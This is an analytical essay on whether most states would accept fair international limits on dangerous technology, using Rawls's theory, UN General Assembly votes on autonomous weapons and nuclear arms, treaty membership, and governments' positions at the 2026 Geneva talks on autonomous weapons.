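# Would most nations accept a just international law on dangerous technology, and who seeks dominance instead?

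## What would a just law on a dangerous technology be, and what exactly is in dispute?

Governments have been trying to put particular weapons under common rules for about a century. In 1925 they banned the use of poison gas in war. They opened a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, one against biological weapons in 1972 and one against chemical weapons in 1993. They are now arguing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and about the most capable AI systems. All of these are dangerous in that they could kill on a very large scale or give their holder power over others.

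Many people who want more rules of this kind think that most countries would accept fair limits, and that a few actors stand in the way because they believe in their own special role, hold a grievance or want power. If that is true, campaigners need to persuade or work around a few governments, but otherwise they face resistance from almost all of them.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Four of the five opponents have nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own), and the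 fifth, Belarus, is a close ally of Russia.

In mid-November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They agreed only to two more years of work on a text. A group of experts will recommend whether that text should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). On the opening day Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed a "handful of governments blocking progress".

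Other evidence suggests weaker support for binding rules. By early September only 76 states had supported negotiating them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That is fewer than half of 163. In Geneva, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany argued for a non-binding agreement, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relayed the Guardian's reporting. None of those six had voted no in October.

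### Two claims

The picture contains two claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.

**The claim about the majority** is that most states would accept limits on a dangerous technology if the limits bound everyone equally. Praise alone doesn't count as acceptance, so the claim would be in doubt if states that praised equal limits then stayed out of the treaty, cheated after joining, or asked for an exception for themselves.

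**The claim about the obstacle** is that a few actors who prefer dominance are the main thing preventing such laws. This may be wrong because the obstructing states are not so few, once we count those that oppose a law but let others do the objecting. Even if they are few, they may want something other than dominance. For example, a government can block a ban because it expects its rival to cheat. The October vote shows how many governments objected that day, but not why.

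Both claims also depend on the law being just. If a state rejects a lopsided treaty, that is no evidence that it would reject a fair one. So the dispute needs some standard of fairness before anyone can count the states that would accept the law.

### Four tests of a just law

A just law, in the sense these claims require, binds strong and weak states alike, has the consent of the states it binds, lets them check that the others are complying, and shares its benefits fairly among them.

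A just law also needs a way to check compliance, because a rule that nobody can check puts countries that obey it at a disadvantage to those that cheat. The parties to the 1972 biological weapons treaty set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after ratifying it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does well on all four. Every party gives up developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The United States and Russia had to destroy enormous stocks, and both have declared that they finished. Nearly every state has chosen to join. Inspectors based in The Hague visit chemical plants and former weapons sites. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, although no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Parties are entitled to help if someone attacks them with gas, and to peaceful trade in chemicals. They are not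 entirely equal, since some seats on the governing council go to states with large chemical industries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly sets unequal obligations, though almost all states have consented to it (India, Pakistan and Israel never joined). The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons, which all other parties renounce. Parties without the bomb must accept inspections, while the five accept them only on terms they choose. In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, the other parties got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Most states think the five should do more to keep that promise. A conference to review the treaty ended without consensus in 2026. A few months later, in October, 150 states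 in the UN's First Committee called on the five to "fully implement their obligations", as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported.

### Satisfied peoples and outlaw states

The best-known philosophical account of who would keep fair terms, and who would not, is *The Law of Peoples* by the American philosopher John Rawls (1999). Rawls imagined that each people sends a representative to agree on rules for all. Each representative tries to do the best for their own side, but behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing how large their territory or population is or how strong their country is compared with the rest. Rawls argued that they would start from equality and see no reason to depart from it, because nobody who might turn out to be weak would agree to privileges for the strong.

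They would settle on eight principles, including that peoples keep their treaties, are equal parties to the agreements that bind them, and may start a war only in self-defence. Any proposal must also satisfy reciprocity, which means that whoever offers terms must think it reasonable for the others to accept them as equals, and not because they are weak or manipulated. The tests of equal obligation and consent express much the same idea.

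Rawls explains why peoples would keep such terms by drawing on the French political thinker Raymond Aron's idea of "peace by satisfaction". Satisfied peoples can meet their needs themselves or through trade. They have no state religion to spread and take no pleasure in ruling foreigners. Such a people will honour fair terms once it is assured that others will too, even where it could profit by breaking them. Rawls meant both liberal democracies and what he calls "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but are peaceful, respect human rights and give their members some say.

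The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes outlaw states as regimes that refuse to comply, either by trying to expand their power or by violating the human rights of their own population. Rawls followed Aron in holding that a single strong state bent on expansion and glory is enough to keep the cycle of war and preparation for war going, however many others are content, which is very close to the popular view.

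It does not settle whether the picture is true. Rawls wrote about "peoples" because "states", as most theorists of international politics describe them, chase power and prestige and could not be relied on to keep a just law. But governments of states cast the votes at the UN. Many of the 163 are neither liberal nor decent in Rawls's sense, and two of the five opponents, the United States and Israel, hold competitive elections. Rawls partly allowed for this. He conceded that actual democracies have oligarchic tendencies and meddle in weaker countries, and he counted a liberal society that goes to war for wealth or empire as an outlaw. Defining outlaws by their conduct is sensible, but it makes "outlaw states refuse just laws" true by definition, so the claim does not explain why a particular government refuses.

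Rawls thought an effective ban on nuclear weapons would be relatively easy among liberal and decent peoples, since they have no reason to fight each other. But as long as outlaw states exist, he thought, these peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold those states at bay. Awkwardly, they would then keep a weapon they deny to others, much as the five recognized nuclear-weapon states do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any government that regards itself as well-behaved and its rival as an outlaw can use the same argument.

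### The strong and the weak disagree about fairness

The veil of ignorance hides how strong each negotiator's own side is, which every real negotiator knows. A country with almost no arms industry gives up little by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons, and the ban takes away a stronger neighbour's advantage. A country in the lead would have to write off years of investment and perhaps send soldiers where it could have sent machines. The Straits Times described the states that have the technology as reluctant to accept limits on it.

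Weak and strong states can both call their positions fair. The weak can appeal to equal rules, and the strong can answer that equal rules impose very unequal burdens, or that a state protecting thirty allies needs more freedom to act than one protecting none. Rawls's theory gives the strong some support. Once equality is the baseline, it allows larger peoples to contribute more to a common organisation and receive proportionately more in return. The council seats in the chemical weapons treaty look like an inequality of this kind. The privilege of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would be easier to defend in this way if it had turned out to be temporary.

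However, there is good reason to be suspicious when the strong make such arguments, because powerful people find it easy to believe that their interests match the world's. Rawls, discussing the historian E. H. Carr, recalled Winston Churchill's remark that the fortunes of the British Empire were inseparable from those of the world.

Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argued that there is a global basic structure, a set of worldwide institutions that is itself a subject of justice, and that Rawls's representatives would choose quite different principles if they took it into account. If he is right, a treaty could treat all states identically and still be unfair to those that start out worse off in the world economy.

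The four tests cannot settle all of these disputes, because governments can weigh them differently in good faith, but they do help in interpreting a refusal. India has long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and a government with that complaint might well accept an equal law. A government that rejects an equal law because it would lose its lead is much more likely to be seeking dominance.

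### What each step of commitment reveals

Governments seldom state plainly what they would accept, so one has to infer it from what they do. They commit to a treaty in steps, and some steps require far more of them than others.

A General Assembly resolution expresses a position but does not bind states. After the committee stage, the full Assembly votes. On 1 December 2025 it adopted that year's resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025), but no state had to change its arsenal as a result. A no vote probably carries more information than a yes vote, since it is less comfortable to vote with a small minority than with a large majority. Abstaining leaves a state free to support or oppose a law later. China, which abstained in October 2026, favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a phrase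 a French analyst quoted to Excélsior in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

**Signature.** A government that signs a treaty must refrain from defeating its purpose, but it is not yet a party. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but three years later its Senate refused to consent to ratification. The signature was good evidence that the president wanted the treaty, but not that the country would accept it.

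**Ratification** is the formal consent that makes a treaty binding on a state, usually after a vote in the legislature. It takes time and political capital, and it gives opponents at home a chance to block the treaty.

Keeping a rule when cheating would be easy is much stronger evidence that a state accepts it than ratifying a treaty, since a state may ratify under pressure and then cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later held its forces responsible for further gas attacks.

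Most arms treaties let parties withdraw. A party can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. On 3 December 2026 the General Assembly again urged it to return, and its delegation replied that its choice of nuclear weapons was irreversible for as long as such weapons exist and hostile forces rely on them, as 조 reported in *유엔총회 ‘북한 핵보유국 불인정’ 핵폐기 결의 채택…북중러 반대*, for Voice of America's Korean service. A state that could build a bomb but has stayed in the treaty for decades, when it could have left, has revealed a good deal about its preferences. It may still have stayed partly to keep an ally's protection or to avoid sanctions.

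### Cooperative security and dominance

Cooperative security means seeking safety through limits that rivals accept together and can verify. Each side gives up the chance to get ahead in exchange for some assurance that its rivals won't get ahead either, and that assurance depends on how well the limits are verified.

Dominance is a lasting lead, large enough to impose one's will on others. It appeals to states because they don't have to trust anyone's promises. A state may want dominance for glory, profit or the obedience of its neighbours, or for safety, believing that a rival too far behind to catch up cannot do much harm.

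States that seek security and states that seek dominance look the same from the outside, since both arm and reject limits. They differ in what they would choose if they could be sure their rivals would keep an agreement. A security-seeking state would then choose restraint by everyone, while a dominance-seeking state would still rather be the only one armed. States usually lack that assurance, especially because one side's defensive arming frightens the other into arming too.

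The motives can also coexist in one government. In a footnote, Rawls quotes Thucydides' account of the speech in which Athenian envoys told the Spartans that Athens would not give up its empire because of "security, honor and self-interest". Rawls took Athens as a case of gluttony for power, which is fair given how the war went. But the envoys put security first, and they also thought that Athens ruled with moderation. A government that wants a permanent lead because it fears what would happen without one will refuse an equal law just as firmly as a government that enjoys ruling. Better inspections might change the frightened government's mind, but they would give the other no reason to accept the law.

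## How have governments voted and signed when such laws were put to them?

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, alongside dozens of other weapons questions. In 2025 its First Committee dealt with 63 texts and agreed on only 14 of them without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The votes that bear most directly on dangerous technology are these, with landmines added because the treaty against them is a well-known equal ban:

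| Subject | Date | Yes–no–abstain | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Dec 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | Dec 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | Dec 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons (committee) | Oct 2026 | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
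| Military AI | Dec 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command | Dec 2025 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Dec 2025 | 119–45–12 | 45 states, mostly nuclear-armed states and their allies |
| Steps towards a world without nuclear weapons (Japan's text) | Dec 2025 | 147–5–26 | China, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia |
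| Arms race in space (general text) | Dec 2025 | 177–2–1 | Israel, United States |
| No first placement of weapons in space (Russian and Chinese approach) | Dec 2025 | 123–52–5 | 52 states, mostly the United States and its allies |
| Landmines | Dec 2025 | 159–1–19 | Russia |

### How much the totals mean

Support for the autonomous weapons texts has hardly changed in four years, and much of the change reflects which states cast a vote. In 2023, 164 states voted yes in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A few weeks later, only 152 voted yes in the full Assembly, where 26 of the 193 members did not vote. In 2024 the total rose between the two stages because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous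 Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The October 2026 vote is best compared with the committee vote of 2025, when 156 states voted yes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee. Support rose by seven between those two votes, so the decline from 166 to 164 to 163 is not a sign of fading support.

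The content of the texts matters more than small differences in the vote count. In its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly encouraged states to keep talking and called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support all of that and still reject any instrument that resulted.

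Delegations also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of that text. Five of them drew no votes against, even from the six states that opposed the text as a whole. The most contested paragraph got 138 yes votes, five noes and 14 abstentions.

Two Assembly votes on AI, held on the same day in December 2025, give a rough idea of how much support falls when the Assembly asks for something more definite. It decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI by 167 votes, with five abstentions. When it turned to AI in nuclear command and demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the command systems, only 118 states voted in favour and 44 abstained.

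Part of the drop probably reflects nuclear politics rather than opposition to the demand itself. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection tend to dislike texts framed around elimination. Even so, more than a third of the UN's members did not vote for the demand, though most had nothing to give up because only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

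Abstentions also matter. In 2025 the Assembly voted on arrangements to assure states without nuclear weapons that nobody will use or threaten to use such weapons against them. Reaching Critical Will recorded 120 votes in favour, none against and 60 abstentions, so nearly a third of the world's governments declined to support the text. The United States and Britain had asked for the vote.

### The opponents change with the subject

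The UN's summary of the December 2025 session lists the states that opposed nine of the texts the Assembly adopted that day. Seventeen states opposed at least one of the nine. The United States and Israel opposed the most, the same seven. Russia opposed five, North Korea four, and Argentina and Burundi three each. The other eleven states, including China, Iran, France, Britain and Ukraine, opposed one each.

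This gives some support to the idea that a handful of governments do most of the objecting. However, the tally somewhat overstates Israeli and American opposition, because two of the nine texts were about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and one of those called for Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also somewhat understates opposition from allies of the United States, because the summary omits names wherever the opposition was too large to list.

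Many states oppose a ban on **nuclear weapons**. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids every party to have, test, use or threaten to use them. Although it treats its parties about as equally as a rule can, 45 states voted against the 2025 resolution promoting it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 36 of the 45 have none of their own. Most of these belong to NATO, whose members count on American nuclear weapons for protection.

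The nuclear-armed states agree on the treaty even when they agree on little else. All nine stayed away from its first review conference in late 2026, ETV Bharat's Telugu edition reported.

Japan proposes a milder nuclear resolution every year, and the nuclear powers are divided on it. In 2025 China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Nicaragua voted against it. In October 2026 the committee passed the latest version by 150 to 7. Jiji Press reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were again among the opponents. The United States and France abstained. The resolution calls on the nuclear-weapon states to honour their assurances to countries without nuclear weapons and to avoid inflammatory rhetoric. Moscow could easily read this as criticism of Russia in particular, since Japan is an American ally and Russia is at war in Ukraine.

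On **weapons in space**, governments line up almost the opposite way. The Assembly's "no first placement" resolution urged early work on a draft treaty, introduced by China and Russia in 2008, that would ban putting weapons in orbit. Fifty-two states voted against the resolution after the United States, Britain, France and India called for a vote. Western governments have long complained that the draft treaty has no means of verification and leaves out missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which both China and Russia have tested.

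Britain sponsors a rival text on responsible behaviour in space, which passed by 168 votes to 6 in 2025. Iran called for a vote on it, and Russia and Iran both spoke to explain their votes. Russia and China voted against this approach when Britain first proposed it in 2020.

Both camps therefore want rules for space, but each wants rules that would restrict the other side more. The same thing happens in smaller rivalries. In November 2026 Pakistan and Belarus proposed a text on limiting conventional arms region by region, and the committee passed it by 180 to 2, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India voted against it, and also opposed a paragraph mentioning arms control proposals for South Asia, where its main rival is Pakistan. Belarus sponsored this text although it regularly opposes rules on autonomous weapons.

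Rivalry does not explain everything, though, because the United States and Russia are voting together on autonomous weapons. Both have invested heavily in the technology. Human Rights Watch (2024) also lists China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as investing heavily in military AI for autonomous weapons, and none of the five voted yes in 2023.

Investment doesn't fully explain the votes either. In the UN General Assembly in 2024, the United States, Britain, France and South Korea all voted yes, though all four invest in military technology. Ukraine, which was using drones to fight for its survival against Russia, abstained, as did Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also have reason to fear Russia.

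### The American switch

Since 2023, nine states have voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons at least once, in committee or in the full UN General Assembly, but only Russia and Belarus have done so every time. Niger voted no in committee in 2023, abstained in the full Assembly a few weeks later and voted yes in 2024. Mali voted no in 2023 and yes in 2024. India voted no, then abstained, and in 2025 was not listed as opposing or abstaining. Israel abstained twice before voting no. Burundi voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, and was not among the opponents in October 2026.

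The United States made the most important switch. It voted yes on 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, then no on 1 December 2025, under Donald Trump, and no again in October 2026.

The change in the US vote could partly reflect differences between the texts, since the 2024 resolution was mainly about holding consultations and the 2025 one looked ahead to negotiations. But the change went well beyond this subject. The United States also backed a similar text on military AI in 2024 and voted against the 2025 version, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the same session it called for votes on several texts that then drew a single no vote, including one on respecting environmental norms in disarmament agreements, which passed by 178 to 1, and one on confidence-building in Central Africa, which passed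 by 171 to 1.

In October 2026 the UN First Committee voted 178 to 1 for a draft resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, and only the United States opposed it, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The committee had passed the same annual draft without a vote from 2022 to 2025.

America's change of vote makes it hard to sort nations into those that accept fair rules and those that don't. Its rivals, armed forces and technology were much the same at both votes on autonomous weapons, but the administration had changed, after an election that Trump won by about one and a half percentage points of the popular vote. A UN vote reflects what the people currently instructing the delegation want, and it is a stretch to call that a national preference when a small swing among voters could have kept it from changing.

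However, a change of government does not explain every reversal. Argentina voted yes in 2024 and abstained in 2025 under the same president, Javier Milei. Trump was already in office when the small arms text passed without a vote in 2025. Some positions also do not change with the government. The United States has stayed outside the landmine treaty under presidents of both parties, and it voted against the nuclear ban treaty under both Biden and Trump. Presumably the positions that last are those the armed forces care about most, though the voting record alone can't prove that.

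The American position can shift in either direction. A campaigner would have counted the United States as part of the majority in 2024 and as a fixed obstacle in 2025. Binding treaties exist partly to deal with such shifts, though a later government can still withdraw, as the first Trump administration did in 2019 from the treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles.

### Who has joined the treaties

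By the harder measure of treaty membership, the older weapons treaties have done very well. In 2025 the figures stood as follows:

- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty** had 191 parties, if one includes North Korea, whose withdrawal the other parties have never formally settled. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention** had 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed but not ratified. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel had not signed.
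- **The Chemical Weapons Convention** had 193 parties. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

(The totals include a few parties that are not UN members, such as the Holy See, which is why a treaty can have 193 parties and still lack four states.)

These lists are short, and some of the states on them probably haven't refused to join. South Sudan, for example, became independent only in 2011 and has had a civil war since. Israel is the only state outside all three treaties. Egypt is outside two, and has tied its position on chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear arsenal, so Israel's staying out has helped to keep Egypt out.

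Three of the five states that opposed the autonomous weapons text in October 2026, the United States, Russia and Belarus, belong to treaties that set binding limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, although the nuclear limits are much lighter for the United States and Russia than for Belarus. Their votes against the autonomous weapons text therefore can't be explained by an objection to arms treaties in general.

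States can disagree about enforcing a treaty even when most of them have joined it. The biological weapons resolution passed without a vote in 2025, but the resolution on carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 155 to 9, with 11 abstentions. One paragraph of the chemical weapons resolution got only 81 votes in favor, with 10 against and 54 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will.

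The nuclear ban treaty has done much worse than the other three. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties. In the December vote, 119 governments called on every state that had not yet joined to do so, though at least 45 of them were not yet parties themselves. Some of these had signed and may well ratify, but the process is slow, particularly for small states with few lawyers.

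The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty casts some doubt on the claim that states will accept a law if it is fair. The nuclear ban treaty, which applies the same rules to everyone, has 74 parties, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their bombs, has 191. One explanation is that the older treaty offered more in return, including inspections of neighbouring states. Another is that most of its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under it and had little to gain by renouncing them again. But NATO members and other allies of the United States would have to give up the protection of American nuclear weapons to join the ban, and they have chosen to keep that protection.

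States also leave treaties they have joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, after living under its equal limits for over a decade. All five border Russia, and after watching its invasion of Ukraine they decided that they might need mines. Russia was the only country to vote against the landmine resolution that December, so the vote does not show how many governments were unwilling to stay bound by the ban.

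### Five states, measured three ways

The size of the opposition in October 2026 depends heavily on what one counts. The five opponents were 2.6 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* described them as "only 5 countries".

On UN estimates for 2025, the United States has about 347 million people, Russia 144 million, North Korea 27 million, Israel 9.5 million and Belarus 9 million. Together they have roughly 536 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 6.5 per cent. Nearly two thirds of those 536 million are Americans, so if the United States returned to its 2024 vote, the share would fall to a little over 2 per cent.

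The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had 12,241 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Russia had 5,459, the United States 5,177, Israel about 90 and North Korea about 50. Belarus has none of its own, though Russia says it has stationed some there. The five countries' total is 10,776, or 88 per cent of the world's warheads.

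China abstained. Counting it among the holdouts raises their share of warheads only to 93 per cent, but raises their share of the world's people from 6.5 per cent to almost a quarter. Whether the holdouts represent a small or a substantial minority of people therefore depends mainly on how one treats China's abstention.

All three measures are somewhat flawed. Counting states gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. Counting people assumes that governments speak for their populations, which is doubtful for North Korea and Belarus in particular. Counting warheads measures the wrong weapon, so it misses countries such as Ukraine and Türkiye, which are very good at autonomous drones but have no nuclear arms. Ukraine abstained in 2024, and Türkiye abstained every year from 2023 to 2025. A tally of autonomous weapons would be better, but no public register of them exists, and the states that have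 the most are under no obligation to declare them.

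## Which governments refuse, and what reasons do they give?

Governments explain themselves more fully in Geneva than in New York, because a decision in Geneva could lead to rules they would have to obey. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can add protocols to it, each restricting one kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Many governments hoped that the review conference of 16–21 November 2026 would start negotiations on a protocol on autonomous weapons.

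### How the conference went

The parties started from a text that a group of government experts had agreed ten weeks earlier. The experts had spent three years on "a set of elements of an instrument", with instructions to leave open whether the instrument would be binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the text monumental when he presented it on 8 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Like several other transcripts of the year's meetings, this one was made by machine, so the wording of statements may be slightly off.

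The main achievement was an agreed definition. In a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), it covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. On the last day, In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting that the final version applies to what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. On this reading, a weapon may fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, but it falls inside if they give it only a class of targets and it chooses among them.

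Any party could block the text, so it became weaker as the deadline approached. Ireland regretted losing the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. In March a Pakistani delegate reminded the United Nations group of a late night in 2023 when delegates "ended up deleting almost everything from the report".

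Supporters of a treaty thought enough of the text had survived. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, had favoured using it as a basis for negotiations. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, said in about a dozen ways that the experts' discussions were over. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

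Russia stalled the conference on its first morning by blocking the agenda because it objected to how observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would take part. It wanted them to speak only at the end, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Campaigners told The Straits Times that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. In September Russia had already told the United Nations preparatory committee that observers had been making "accusatory, politicized statements" since 2022, and it accepted the usual rules for that meeting only. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 had lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

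The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within one year.

Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She regretted that disputes over procedure had kept the parties from reviewing how well they carry out existing rules.

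The consensus rule partly explains why so many supporters got so little. Nobody had to vote, so we don't know how many governments would have voted against the seven states' proposal. Governments' own statements are a better guide to their positions.

### The governments that object

**Russia** has the plainest position. It told the United Nations committee in September that humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. It also insisted that the Geneva convention, where Russia has a veto, was the best place to discuss the subject and that taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who said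 in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

**The United States** reversed its vote in the UN General Assembly after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, but its position in Geneva changed much less, because it already preferred a non-binding text under Biden. In 2023, the State Department said that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States argued that humanitarian law already provides the prohibitions and regulations, and that states should spell out how they apply to autonomous weapons. It had proposed draft articles to do this. Trump's delegation took a similar line in September 2026, when it praised the experts' definition and asked for several more years, with more sessions each year and smaller groups for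 legal and technical questions.

The United States may no longer want even guidelines. It signed a non-binding blueprint on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, along with more than 60 other countries. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed the follow-up, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel all refused, according to Hiebert. He also reports that Trump promises American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 national security strategy. A government with that aim would have a reason to refuse a treaty even if all its stated objections were met.

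**Israel** has said less. In September it called the convention the right forum, said it was ready to keep talking, and stressed twice that the experts' text left open what kind of instrument would follow. It also mentioned terrorist organisations that abuse international law. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, listed Israel, the United States and Russia as states that would oppose binding rules.

**North Korea** is not a party to the convention, so it had no say in Geneva. The Straits Times reported that it boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system in the week before the conference, so a wish for a stronger text is unlikely to explain its no vote in New York. **Belarus** has simply voted with Russia.

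**India** did not vote no in October, but Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, counts it among the "key opponents of negotiations", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). India's own statements mostly support this. It welcomed the experts' text and then asked for a mandate that would give them time to "continue deliberations". It warned against stigmatising new technologies and hindering legitimate research, and it did not want a second set of rules developed elsewhere. It also said that states face "different security realities", which probably reflects a real concern, since India borders two nuclear-armed rivals.

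**China**'s position is the hardest to classify. It abstained in New York, but in September it told the UN committee that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, without saying whether the rules should be binding. In 2018 it had told the same forum that it wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous weapons, though not against developing them, and it defined such weapons very narrowly. That kind of ban would restrict China little. Its armed forces have been prototyping AI that can pilot combat vehicles and identify and strike targets, according to Georgetown University researchers whom Hiebert cites. As long as Russia and the United States object, China can sound open to a treaty without having to decide whether to sign one.

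### The governments in between

Three American allies neither accepted nor rejected a binding law in their statements. **Britain** wanted a new mandate that would "command broad support" and preserve the consensus reached in September. **Japan** wanted to keep discussing the subject until there were rules that everyone, including the "major players", could accept. **South Korea** also stressed the need to include all the major states. A government that will only move together with Russia and the United States in effect gives them a veto over its position. These statements fit the Guardian's report that all three countries argued for a non-binding agreement in November.

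**Turkey** was much blunter. It restated its "consistent position" that the experts' work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. It also objected to any reading of the text that would require constant human control over a weapon, or oblige states to share source code or training data. Turkey should count among the refusers, although it has not voted no in New York.

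Press reports disagree about **France** and **Germany**. According to NPR, as relayed by IBTimes UK, both were among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. The Guardian had both arguing for a non-binding agreement. Their statements in September support neither account in full:

- France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. It did not say that the instrument should be binding.
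- Germany said it wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument". It asked for neither negotiations nor binding force.

France was willing to negotiate and Germany to carry on, but neither had committed to a treaty. Both had also written a paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out the options without recommending any. Unless they changed their minds by November, they belong with Britain and Japan, though France is a little closer to the treaty's supporters.

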